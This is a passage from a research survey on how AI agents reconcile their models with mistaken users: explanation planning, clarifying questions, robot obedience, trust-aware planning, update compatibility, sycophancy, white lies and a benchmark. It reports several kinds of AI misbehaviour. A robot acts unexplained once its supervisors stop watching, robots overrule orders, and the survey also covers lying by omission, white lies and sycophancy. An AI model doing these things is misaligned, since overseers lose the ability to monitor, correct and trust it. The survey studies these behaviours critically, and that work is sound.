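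R(E) = Σ P(M), over all models M in which the plan looks optimal after E

A conformant explanation has R(E) = 1, so it works whichever of the models the user has. To explain itself this way, the search robot has to give the user three corrections: it can't use its hands, clearing rubble takes hands, and one of the paths is closed.

The agent can check two models instead of all 2ᵏ. In the most permissive model, every uncertain item takes the value that makes the task easier, and in the strictest, every item takes the one that makes it harder. A plan that works in the strictest model works in all of them. If it is also optimal in the most permissive model, no other model has a better plan, because that plan would work in the permissive model too. The agent adds corrections until its plan passes both tests, which in the worst case means reporting every difference.

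The drawback is that users hear things they already know. The commander in the example knew that clearing rubble takes hands, and Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such redundancy can annoy people and reduce their trust. The same method can produce one explanation for several people with different beliefs, but an explanation that works for a whole rescue team will probably tell most members something they already know.

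Uncertainty about what the user believes is a bigger problem for an agent that conforms than for one that corrects. An agent can add a correction to cover another possible belief, but it can take only one route, and a route that seems sensible to a user with the old map may seem foolish to one with the new map.

### When a question costs less

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the commander already has the updated map. Each message or question costs 1, and clearing the rubble adds 10 units of plan cost, weighted by α = 0.3. The robot can clear the rubble and report the blocked passage, or use the openings and report all three changes. It can also ask whether the commander has the updated map and explain only if the answer is no.

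| Robot's choice | Cost if the commander has the old map (40%) | Cost if the commander has the new map (60%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the rubble | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explain the openings | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask first | 4 | 1 | 2.2 |

Clearing the rubble is even worse than its score indicates, because a commander with the new map would see that it was unnecessary. Asking is better than explaining whenever the chance that the commander has the new map is above one third. More generally, a question is worthwhile if its burden on the commander is less than the burden of the explanation it might save, multiplied by the probability of saving it. If the commander is so busy that answering is as much of a burden as hearing three messages, the robot should just explain.

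Sreedharan and colleagues call a plan for asking and explaining a conditional explanation. The agent searches a tree in which each question has one branch for "yes" and one for "no", and scores the two branches as

min(c₁, c₂) + γ · max(c₁, c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs that remain after each answer. A lower γ makes the agent more willing to gamble on the convenient answer. But this score ignores how likely each answer is, even though the annotated model contains the probabilities. In the building, with γ = 0.5, asking scores 2.5 in total and always beats explaining. If the chance of the new map were only 5 percent, asking would really cost 3.85 on average.

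The robot also uses the questions to find out whether the user will accept the plan. Once it knows they will, it can stop asking, even if they are wrong about other things. Sreedharan and colleagues worry that this, like giving minimal explanations, may be lying by omission.

An agent that knows nothing about the user's model can learn about it from objections. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot proposes a plan with an explanation. The human either accepts the plan or objects by pointing out any corrections that don't fit their model, explaining why the plan would fail, or offering a shorter plan. This shifts much of the work to the human, who has to look for a better plan before accepting. A commander in the middle of a rescue may accept because they have no time to look.

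### Working back from the instruction to the outcome

Questions about beliefs are less useful when the instruction itself is based on a mistake. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) distinguishes two ways of handling such an instruction. An agent executes the instruction literally if its estimate of the requirements never goes beyond what the user stated. It is outcome aligned if its result meets all the real requirements although the user has still not stated them all.

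To be outcome aligned, an agent has to work out what the user expected to happen. Mechergui and Sreedharan do this for users who want the agent to reach certain states and avoid others. They assume that the user chose a reward that works in the user's own model, meaning that every optimal policy there does what the user wants. If some optimal policy in that model visits a state, the user can't have wanted to forbid it. If some optimal policy skips a state, the user can't have required it. Writing x^π(s) for how often policy π visits state s, this leaves two sets of candidates:

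- Possibly forbidden: states with x^π(s) = 0 for every optimal π in Mᵁ
- Possibly required: states with x^π(s) > 0 for every optimal π in Mᵁ

The agent then uses these sets as follows:

1. Look in its own model for a policy that visits every possibly required state and avoids every possibly forbidden one.
2. If there is one, follow it without asking anything.
3. If not, find a policy that comes as close as possible, and ask the user about a state where it falls short.
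4. Turn the answer into a firm requirement or drop that state from the candidates, then try again.
5. Stop when a suitable policy turns up or when it is clear that none exists.

A user might confuse two switches and reward pressing the one that leads to the unsafe state. In the user's model, every optimal policy reaches the safe state and none reaches the unsafe one. The agent can meet both expectations by pressing the other switch, so it does that without asking. The user gets the right outcome but sees the agent press what they think is the wrong switch, so the agent may still have to explain why.

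Mechergui and Sreedharan don't simply treat high-reward states as goals and low-reward states as forbidden, because people also use rewards to suggest how to do a task, and they leave out outcomes they think are certain or impossible. Someone who thinks a robot can't jump onto the table won't penalise it for doing so.

The researchers tested the method on five kinds of navigation task, on grids of up to 12 by 12 squares. Depending on the task and grid size, it asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as a clue to the true one, took less than a second but left between 0.9 and 6 expectations unmet on average. This comparison is uneven because the simplified version could not ask questions. Another method that does ask questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

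The new method violated no expectations, but its design guarantees this as long as the agent has the user's exact model and the user answers correctly. In the tests, a program supplied the answers, whereas a real user who is confused about the switches might also misunderstand a question.

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, drop the requirement that the agent know the user's model. Their example is a tourist who asks for a route to a museum and doesn't know that the city has a metro. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, and may want to, but doesn't mention it because every route they can imagine goes that way. The agent collects such unavoidable points from every model the user might have, and asks about them only until it can either satisfy all the wishes that remain possible or rule out doing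 so. It chooses the question s with the lowest expected cost:

Q(s) = c(s) + P(yes) · V(yes) + P(no) · V(no)

Here c(s) is the cost of asking, and V is the expected cost of the questions still needed after each answer. Tulli and colleagues prove that the agent should first ask about points it can't reach at all, because it can't settle on a plan until it knows whether the user wants them.

With simulated users on 8-by-8 grids, this strategy needed about 3 questions, compared with nearly 12 when asking about everything. In one of the four environments, however, asking about everything also took only about 3. On 4-by-4 grids, the strategy asked 22 to 41 percent fewer questions.

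Both methods have the agent ask what the user wants without correcting what the user believes. A tourist who hears "Do you want to cross the river?" still doesn't know about the metro, and will probably say yes because they see no alternative. The agent would do better to explain that the metro is faster but misses the river, and then ask which the tourist prefers. This takes one correction, and the tourist can then choose knowing both options. Language models may need prompting to ask. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) reports that none of four models asked on its own, and that asking improved their guesses about users' goals only in some domains.

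### When overruling an order helps

An agent that obeys every order conforms in the simplest way. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied when a robot could do better. In their set-up, a human knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. The probability of an order *a* is proportional to exp(Q(*a*)/β), where Q(*a*) is its value to the human and a larger β means more mistakes. The robot sees only the orders, and infers from them how much the human cares about features such as speed or safety. Milli and colleagues measure two things:

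- Obedience = P(the robot does what the human ordered)
- Autonomy advantage = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot's autonomy advantage is how much better it does than a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that this advantage is never negative in expectation if the robot has a correct model of the human and acts on its average estimate of what the human wants. The advantage is positive unless the human is perfectly rational. The robot learns from past orders what the human cares about, so it can recognise a bad order as a mistake. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains over obeying, though it also learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence.

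But these mistakes are random, while a user with a false belief makes the same one every time. The user who confuses the switches would keep ordering the robot to press the unsafe one. A robot that assumes the user only slips occasionally would grow increasingly confident that the user wants the unsafe state. So this result supports overruling careless users more than misinformed ones. For a misinformed user, the robot also needs to infer what the user believes, as in expectation alignment.

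The robot's own model can be wrong too. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the human cared about obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot that considered irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to but still gained from its autonomy. If the commander sends the robot the long way round because of a gas main, but the robot's model can't represent gas leaks, the robot will treat the detour as a mistake and go straight over the main.

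Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect such a gap. If a robot considers only the length of a route and the commander picks the middle one of three, no preference for short or long routes can explain the choice, which suggests that a feature is missing. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order were its only evidence. If it would have refused too many, it keeps obeying after the trial. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

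The check can reveal what the robot has missed only if it affects the user's orders. It won't show that the robot has mistaken a dangerous gap for a passage if the commander doesn't know about the gap either. It also takes several orders to reveal what one question might, because the robot in this set-up can only obey or overrule. If the robot could ask why the commander wants the long route, it might learn about the gas main immediately. Milli and colleagues recommend that, for now, designers make robots err on the side of obedience.

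### Letting the user correct the robot

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* allows for mistakes on both sides. When the user of a wheelchair-mounted arm asks why it can't do something, a language model looks for one of these reasons:

- The robot doesn't recognise that kind of object.
- It recognises the object but hasn't detected one nearby.
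- It has never learned the action.
- It knows the action but thinks that something has to happen first.
- Nothing is in the way, and the user only thought there was.

The user can accept the explanation or dispute it. If they insist that a cup is on the table, the same language model looks for the cup in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If the cup still can't be found, the robot adds it to its model because the user says it is there.

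The researchers tested this on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The system correctly explained undetected objects every time, explained unmet requirements 79 percent of the time, and made a correct recovery suggestion 78 percent of the time. Some errors came from the robot's labels. It had stored a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took to mean a bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual terms raised the score for unmet requirements to 92 percent. The researchers haven't yet run a user study, so it is unclear how often people would accept a wrong explanation or dispute a correct one.

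Taking the user's word makes sense when they are sitting at the table, but a commander outside a building knows less about its passages than the robot inside. Standard model reconciliation has the opposite weakness because it always changes the user's model to match the agent's. The agent needs a way to judge whether it or the user is more likely to be right.

### Measuring who is right in a disagreement

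An agent's overall accuracy is a poor guide, because disagreements are exactly the cases where one side has made a mistake. Suppose the agent is right about a yes-or-no fact with probability a, the user is right with probability u, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the agent is right is

r = a(1 − u) / [a(1 − u) + u(1 − a)]

For an agent that is right 95 percent of the time, this gives:

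| How often the user is right | How often the agent is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 60% | 93% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 98% | 28% |

The same agent should therefore correct a newcomer far more readily than an expert. The stakes also matter. If correcting gains g over conforming when the agent is right and loses h when it is wrong, correcting is better on average when r, the probability that the agent is right, exceeds h/(g + h). If a wrong correction loses nine times as much as a right one gains, r has to exceed 90 percent. An agent below the threshold should conform or, if there is time, check again or ask.

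Designers can measure r directly by recording what the agent and the user each believe before either acts, checking the disputed facts afterwards, and counting how often the agent was right. They should do this separately for different kinds of fact, since a robot may be reliable about its own battery and unreliable about whether a door is open. Asking users what they believed would also show how many of the apparent disagreements existed only in the agent's estimate of the user's model.

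The agent can't learn what the user wants by inspecting the building, so it should usually ask, after correcting any false belief that could distort the answer. For disputed facts about the world, it can give its evidence along with the correction, so that the user can check the claim instead of only deciding whether to trust the agent. For example, if a robot reports that a passage is open and shows the camera image, the commander may notice that the opening is a shadow.

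## How people respond to surprises, corrections and omissions

Over enough tasks, conforming to people's mistaken expectations should take more work in total than correcting them once, provided that people accept the correction and remember it.

### When a correction pays for itself

In the collapsed building, the robot can send three messages and use the new openings, or send one message about the blocked passage and clear rubble at an extra cost of x. Suppose it makes the trip n times, and fresh rubble falls between trips so that it has to clear the corridor each time. With α again setting how many messages one unit of extra cost is worth, the totals are:

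- Correct: 3
- Conform: 1 + n · αx

Correcting has the lower score, and is therefore better, once n > 2/(αx). If x is 10 and α is 0.05, clearing the rubble is better for a single trip, scoring 1.5 against 3 for correcting. The two choices tie at four trips, and correcting is better for five or more.

But the commander may accept that the passage is blocked and still doubt that two walls have turned into openings. Suppose they believe in the openings with probability p. If the robot fails to convince them, it has to clear the rubble anyway. This possibility raises the threshold to 2/(pαx), so if p is one half, the robot needs more than eight trips to benefit.

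Commanders also forget, or hand over to a colleague who has only the old map. Let f be the chance, before each later trip, that the robot has to send all its messages again. Correcting is then cheaper when n > 2(1 − f)/(αx − 2f), and never if αx is no greater than 2f. With αx at 0.5 as before:

| Chance of having to start again before each trip | Correcting is cheaper after |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 trips |
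| 10% | 6 trips |
| 20% | 16 trips |
| 25% or more | Never |

A robot waiter that meets new customers every evening is near the bottom of this table, and a coding assistant that works with one programmer for a year is probably near the top.

Some evidence suggests that the early tasks matter most. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from nearly 8,000 people. Users settled on a way of phrasing their requests within a handful of sessions, and the wording they tried early on came back 5 to 50 times more often than other wording. The logs record how people write, which is only indirect evidence of what they believe, and they can't establish causes. Still, a user who starts with a wrong idea of what an assistant can do may build habits on it within days.

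### Planning around the supervisor's trust

A robot can also conform for a while and then stop. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023) assume that supervisors who trust a robot watch it less and are slower to interrupt it. Their robot follows explicable plans while trust is low and switches to its own best plans, without explaining them, once trust is high.

They model this as a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing repeated choices with uncertain results. Each state is a level of trust, and at level i the supervisor monitors the robot with probability ω(i), which falls as trust rises. Before each task, the robot chooses an explicable plan, its optimal plan or something in between. Trust then changes as follows:

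- After a perfectly explicable plan, it rises by one level.
- After any other plan π, it rises with probability 1 − ω(i), because a supervisor who wasn't watching learns only that the robot reached its goal.
- It stays the same with probability ω(i) · P(π), where P(π) is higher for plans closer to what the supervisor expects.
- It falls by one level with probability ω(i) · (1 − P(π)).

At the top level trust can't rise any further, so it stays there instead.

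The expected cost of a plan at level i is

(1 − ω(i)) · Cₑ(π) + ω(i) · C_watched(π)

where Cₑ is the cost of the plan and any explanation. C_watched is the cost if the supervisor is looking. For a surprising plan, it includes the work done before the supervisor stops the robot and a penalty for missing the goal. The robot minimises the total over all future tasks, with later costs counting for less.

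Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated from people's behaviour in their experiment that supervisors monitor the robot 72 percent of the time at the lowest of four trust levels, and 64, 52 and 23 percent of the time at the next three. A completely unexpected plan would therefore lower trust 64 percent of the time at the second level but only 23 percent of the time at the highest. In most settings they tried, the robot's best policy was to conform to the supervisor's expectations at the two lower levels and act on its own model at the two higher ones. In a simulated Mars rover task, where the supervisor thought the robot's best plans were impossible, the robot conformed until it reached the highest level. Starting from the lowest level, its expected cost was 179, compared with 416 for a robot that always conformed.

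The researchers recruited 79 people, nearly all students, to supervise a simulated office robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could either watch the robot or label images for 100 extra points. They gained 100 points if the robot reached its goal, gained 50 if they stopped it partway, and lost 200 if it failed. Their map differed from the robot's. After each round, they rated their trust in the robot, and the rating determined which of four tasks it did next. One group had the trust-aware robot. The other groups had a robot that always conformed, always followed its own best plan, or chose between the two at random.

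| Task | Cost of the explicable plan | Cost of the robot's best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest trust) | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 (highest trust) | 500 | 19 |

The total cost, including the minutes people spent monitoring, averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the one that always conformed. Trust in the last round, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one and 0.39 for the one that always followed its own best plan. All these differences were statistically significant. Trust grew faster with the robot that always conformed, but not significantly.

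The twentyfold saving comes almost entirely from the fourth task. Ten rounds of any other task would cost at most 170, plus about 30 for monitoring. The experiment therefore shows that a single task can make conforming very costly, but it gives little evidence about the saving in ordinary work. The analysis also excludes people who monitored in three rounds or fewer, including those who trusted the robot from the start.

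None of the four robots explained anything. In the fourth task, participants could see that the robot's best route would work, since it had a cost of 19 on their own map, against 13 for the route they expected. One message about the obstacle on the expected route might have been enough to justify the robot's choice. The trust-aware robot never sends that message, and its supervisor ends up trusting it highly but still has the same wrong map.

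In Zahedi and Sreedharan's model, trust can even grow because nobody observed the robot. This is harmless if the robot's own model is correct, as they assume. If it may be wrong, they suggest a heavy penalty for failing unobserved, so that the robot doesn't build more trust than it deserves.

### Updates that break users' habits

Users of a system that gives advice learn where it tends to be wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. If she keeps relying on it for them, she may make worse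 decisions even though the software is more accurate overall.

Write h₁ and h₂ for the old and new versions, m(x) for "the user trusts the system on case x", and A(x, u) for "u is the right action in case x". An update is compatible with the user's habits if, for every x,

m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

In other words, wherever the user rightly trusted the old version, the new version is right too. Developers often can't track what each user trusts, so Bansal and colleagues also define a simpler score: of the cases the old version got right, the share the new version also gets right.

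In an experimental game, online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective with help from an AI called Marvin. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent for some player-AI teams. These teams did better than before if the update introduced no new errors, but worse than teams without an update if it made Marvin wrong about new kinds of object.

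Under these payments, a player can earn less after Marvin improves. A player who knows all of Marvin's old errors accepts 80 percent of its recommendations and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. The new version errs on 15 percent of objects, and in the worst case the player accepts its recommendations on all of them. Until the player notices, the average drops to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

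Ordinary retraining does not prevent this. Bansal and colleagues retrained two kinds of model with more data on three tasks: predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Accuracy rose every time, but the new models got right only 40 to 76 percent of the cases that the old models had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors to the training objective made the new models more compatible with the old ones. The first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, but further gains reduced it more.

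A compatible update conforms to what users have learned. The developer could instead correct users by telling them where the new version goes wrong, but only if the developer knows where that is. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines six updates across four families of open-weight language models. New versions failed some questions that the old ones had answered correctly, such as which animal is the loudest on Earth. These were not just the questions that had been hardest for the old model, and no single signal predicted them across all the updates.

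Users may not notice the change themselves. In *What Lies Beneath*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked people to identify faces in historical photographs over eight trials, during which the face-recognition model could change without notice. They also had ten regular users of a photo-identification website keep diaries for two weeks while comparing an old model with a new one. People struggled to notice the change and developed conflicting theories about what the models did.

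For example, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chatbots every day for a month. Partway through, Mistral, a French AI company, moved the study's account to a new interface. To a user, the change looked mainly like a renamed option, but the average score its chatbot gave presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. On five of the eight measures, every daily result after the change fell outside the earlier range.

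Telling people that a system has changed helps, even without details. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), summarising earlier experiments, reports that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that a bare notice of an update can help repair trust after a failure. Chat logs studied by Zhu and colleagues also support this. Users could see whether they were opening GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and those who switched to the newer model went back to trying different ways of asking.

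### Whether people accept corrections

People don't always add a correction to their model, although model reconciliation assumes they will. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an account of research at the French business school, describes three experiments on how people treat AI advice that contradicts them. As long as events matched their expectations, participants tended to dismiss the advice, often assuming that the AI was malfunctioning. After an unexpected event, they stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own and tried to make sense of what had happened.

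This is a problem for an agent that wants to correct its user in advance. A commander who has seen nothing odd may take a report of two new openings as a sign of a broken sensor. The commander might be more likely to believe the report after watching the robot find the expected passage blocked. The experiments don't test this directly, but they suggest that an early correction needs supporting evidence.

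Some corrections change people's minds. Earlier studies mentioned in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* found that talking with a chatbot can make people meaningfully less certain of a conspiracy theory, particularly if the chatbot addresses their own version of it. If people will reconsider a belief they hold that firmly, it should be easier to convince them that their map is outdated. But a conversation about one belief takes far more effort than the one message the planner counts.

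A partial change of mind can also show up in a survey without changing a person's plan. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a belief switch, in which a person changes sides, from a belief shift, in which they only become more or less sure. A commander who goes from 95 to 70 percent sure that a wall is still standing has shifted a lot, but will still stop a robot that drives at it.

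Even when people benefit from disagreement, they may not like it. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their view, one that challenged it, or an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. People who talked to the affirming one enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one.

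In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in three experiments with 2,405 people. One conversation with an agreeable AI made participants more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, yet they trusted and preferred that AI.

Both studies concern quarrels and relationships, where nobody can check the answer directly. A programmer whose assistant agrees with a wrong diagnosis will soon find out, because the program will still fail. The results therefore apply best to tasks where the user never sees the consequences of a mistake. In those tasks, an agent that learns from its user's satisfaction will learn to stop correcting the user.

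A wrong correction also makes later ones less effective. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites findings that people give visible failures more weight than successes, and that one algorithm's poor performance makes them less willing to use unrelated ones. In the arithmetic above, each false alarm lowers p. If p drops from 0.8 to 0.4, it takes 10 trips instead of 5 to justify the messages.

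### When people accept too much

The opposite problem is a user who believes whatever the agent tells them. Researchers call it overreliance when people go along with an AI that is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* attributes such results to people's choice about whether an explanation is worth the effort of engaging with. In some situations they do engage, and rely less on wrong advice. A simple calculation shows what might drive this choice. If the agent is right with probability a and accepting a mistake causes a loss of h, checking its advice is worthwhile when the effort is less than (1 − a) · h. If the agent is right 95 percent of the time and a mistake causes a loss of 20 units, a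 check that takes more than one unit of effort isn't worth making.

So people scrutinize a more reliable agent less, and longer explanations reduce their scrutiny further. The agent can do better by making its explanations easier to check. A commander can verify from a photograph in seconds that a passage has closed, but will probably accept without checking the claim that the rubble corridor is now the best route.

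Users' own reports are a poor measure of whether an explanation works. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, changed the explanations that accompanied an AI's advice, as a model update might. People followed the advice as often as before, but their trust and satisfaction could change, depending partly on how well the new explanations fitted what they already believed. An agent that chose explanations by user satisfaction could end up telling people what they already thought.

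### What people think of white lies

An agent that finds honest corrections too long or too unwelcome could say something false instead. In the search-and-rescue survey by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 147 people judged three ways of misleading a teammate for the good of the team:

- *Belief shaping:* say that an unexplored area is clear, so that the teammate searches elsewhere.
- *White lie:* justify a detour with an invented blocked door.
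- *Blocking the way:* obstruct the teammate's path, so that they have to unlock a door that the other searcher also needs to use.

One group imagined shaping a human teammate's beliefs, another judged a robot that did this to a human, and the last imagined doing it to a robot. Most people were either for or against it, with few in the middle. It made little difference who was misleading whom, or whether the teammate would find out.

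People were more receptive to the white lie, and about 60 percent approved of telling it to a robot. If the teammate was going to find out, people still approved only when that teammate was a robot. Reactions were mixed when one human blocked another's way, and support was higher when a robot did the blocking. About 60 percent approved of blocking a robot's way.

The survey also included an honest alternative, a true summary such as "the left and right blocks are not connected", which the searcher had not used when planning the route. Only 15 percent objected to telling this to a human teammate, and support was higher when a robot gave or received the explanation. People apparently care more about whether an explanation is true than whether it retraces the agent's reasoning, which supports using methods that build an explanation after choosing a plan.

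But nobody in the survey was actually misled. Participants imagined misleading a teammate or watched a robot do so, and their approval dropped when the teammate would find out, which suggests that they didn't expect the teammate to take it well. Discovery becomes more likely over many tasks. If each lie has a 5 percent chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one of ten does is about 40 percent. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite a similar worry about placebos, which work only while patients trust their doctors and lose their effect as the practice becomes known.

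In the British consent case Chester v Afshar (2004), a surgeon had failed to mention a 1 to 2 percent risk of paralysis. The court held him liable without requiring the patient to prove that she would never have had the operation. By that standard, leaving out a fact can wrong someone even if knowing it would not have changed their decision, and a minimal explanation leaves out such facts.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

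The Boeing 737 MAX was designed to conform to pilots' expectations, but pilots did not know how it did so. Its engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and at steep angles they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. This helped the aircraft meet the rules on handling and feel like its predecessor.

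Boeing wanted pilots of the older model to switch without simulator training. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators required such training. In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Not knowing about MCAS did pilots little harm while it worked. But it relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft then crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in 2019 that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training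 had made it harder for crews to respond.

That was one of nine contributing factors, along with the reliance on one sensor and a badly calibrated replacement part. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely, without knowing what MCAS was.

Boeing had expected every crew to react like that. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Boeing was therefore wrong about how crews would behave in a real emergency.

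Boeing issued instructions after the first crash, but they did not prevent a second. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced a similar fault and switched off the motor. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew then could not turn the stabiliser by hand, and when they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft, including its high speed.

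MCAS followed a fixed rule and did not estimate what the pilots believed. An agent that did might do better. If a pilot undoes its action 20 times, either the pilot has misunderstood something or the agent has bad data. In both cases, the agent should stop and tell the pilot what it was doing and why.

But Boeing already knew that pilots were unaware of MCAS and had a commercial reason not to tell them, so knowing what users believe would not have been enough. A planner that counts only messages and extra plan cost would also leave pilots uninformed, even without a commercial motive, because knowing about MCAS would not change how a pilot flies when everything works. To see the value of the correction, the agent has to consider what its user would need to know if the agent's sensors or software failed, and tell the user before that happens.

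## What today's assistants do with mistaken requests

The programmer who asks an assistant to reinstall a package that is already there is making a claim and giving an order. The assistant can respond to each differently, which gives four possibilities:

| | Reinstalls the package | Switches to the right environment |
|---|---|---|
| Goes along with the diagnosis | The error and the false belief both remain | The error goes, but the programmer thinks reinstalling fixed it |
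| Says the diagnosis is wrong | The error remains, but the programmer knows why | The error goes, and the programmer knows why |

Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model tells users what they want to hear. A common test checks whether the model agrees with a false statement or drops a correct answer when the user objects. An assistant could pass such a test and still reinstall the package, so researchers need to measure its actions separately.

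### Coding agents in real sessions

The 100 coding conversations that Ruan and colleagues had experts read give some evidence about actions. In the 47 where the user's instruction was incomplete or incorrect, the agents did the following:

- In 22 conversations (47 percent), the agent carried out the instruction as written.
- In 16 (34 percent), it asked for clarification but accepted the user's mistaken view of the problem.
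- In 9 (19 percent), it recognised what was missing or wrong and acted on it.

With only 47 cases, the true share of agents that adapt could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 33 percent. Even at 33 percent, most flawed instructions would go uncorrected.

The experts traced 25 of the 47 flawed instructions to the user's limited view of the project. They attributed another 17 to preferences, past experience or expertise that led the user to misread the evidence, and found neither cause in the remaining 5. Following the instruction literally could not have worked at all in 19 cases, but would have made some progress in the other 28. Partial progress can hide a mistake because a user who sees it has less reason to question the instruction.

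The experts had no separate label for an agent that points out the mistake and waits for a decision, so the 19 percent doesn't measure how often agents correct their users first. The researchers also didn't report separate results for instructions that contained something wrong and those that only left something out, though adding an unstated requirement is usually less delicate than telling someone that their diagnosis is wrong.

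### Testing whether models look past the request

To test more models under controlled conditions, Ruan and colleagues built the BASIS benchmark from 390 invented cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software, 100 about teaching and 70 about culture. In each case, a user who has seen only part of the situation forms a false belief and makes a request based on it. The model receives what the user saw and asked for, but not the false belief or the facts. In the Python case, it would receive the error message and the request to reinstall.

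In one of the cultural cases, a Western home cook tries to dissolve Chinese sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock cube. The models InternLM and GPT-5 both gave plausible cooking advice, but only GPT-5 addressed the cook's mistake. It explained that the paste didn't belong in the pot and described how to prepare it, while InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste blend in.

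The researchers compared two ways of asking for help:

- *Separate:* one prompt asks the model to infer the user's belief, another asks about the user's background, and a third simply asks for a solution. The model answers the third without seeing its other answers.
- *Guided:* a single prompt tells the model to infer the user's belief and background and to use them in its solution.

They also repeated the guided test with five or ten turns of earlier interaction, which showed more of what the user had tried and seen. Solutions received a score from 0 to 100. Averaged over the four subjects, the scores were:

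| Model | Separate | Guided | Guided, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to consider the user's belief raised its score by 13 points, the largest gain of any model. The model could evidently infer more about the user than it used when just asked for help. But the same instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score on questions about preferences from 31.9 to 27.5.

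Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the gain. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to think step by step without mentioning the user's beliefs, it scored 26.0, barely more than with the plain request. In another test, supplying accurate information about the user's beliefs generally improved the solutions, but supplying information about a user from a different case made them worse on average. An assistant that guesses wrongly about its user may therefore do worse than one that doesn't guess.

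Including the history of the user's earlier attempts made a bigger difference than the instruction did. Those attempts often help show what is really wrong, and a model without them may lack the evidence. But the researchers didn't test the plain request with this history. A coding agent usually has plenty of history, so the benchmark doesn't show how much a reminder to consider the user's beliefs would help it.

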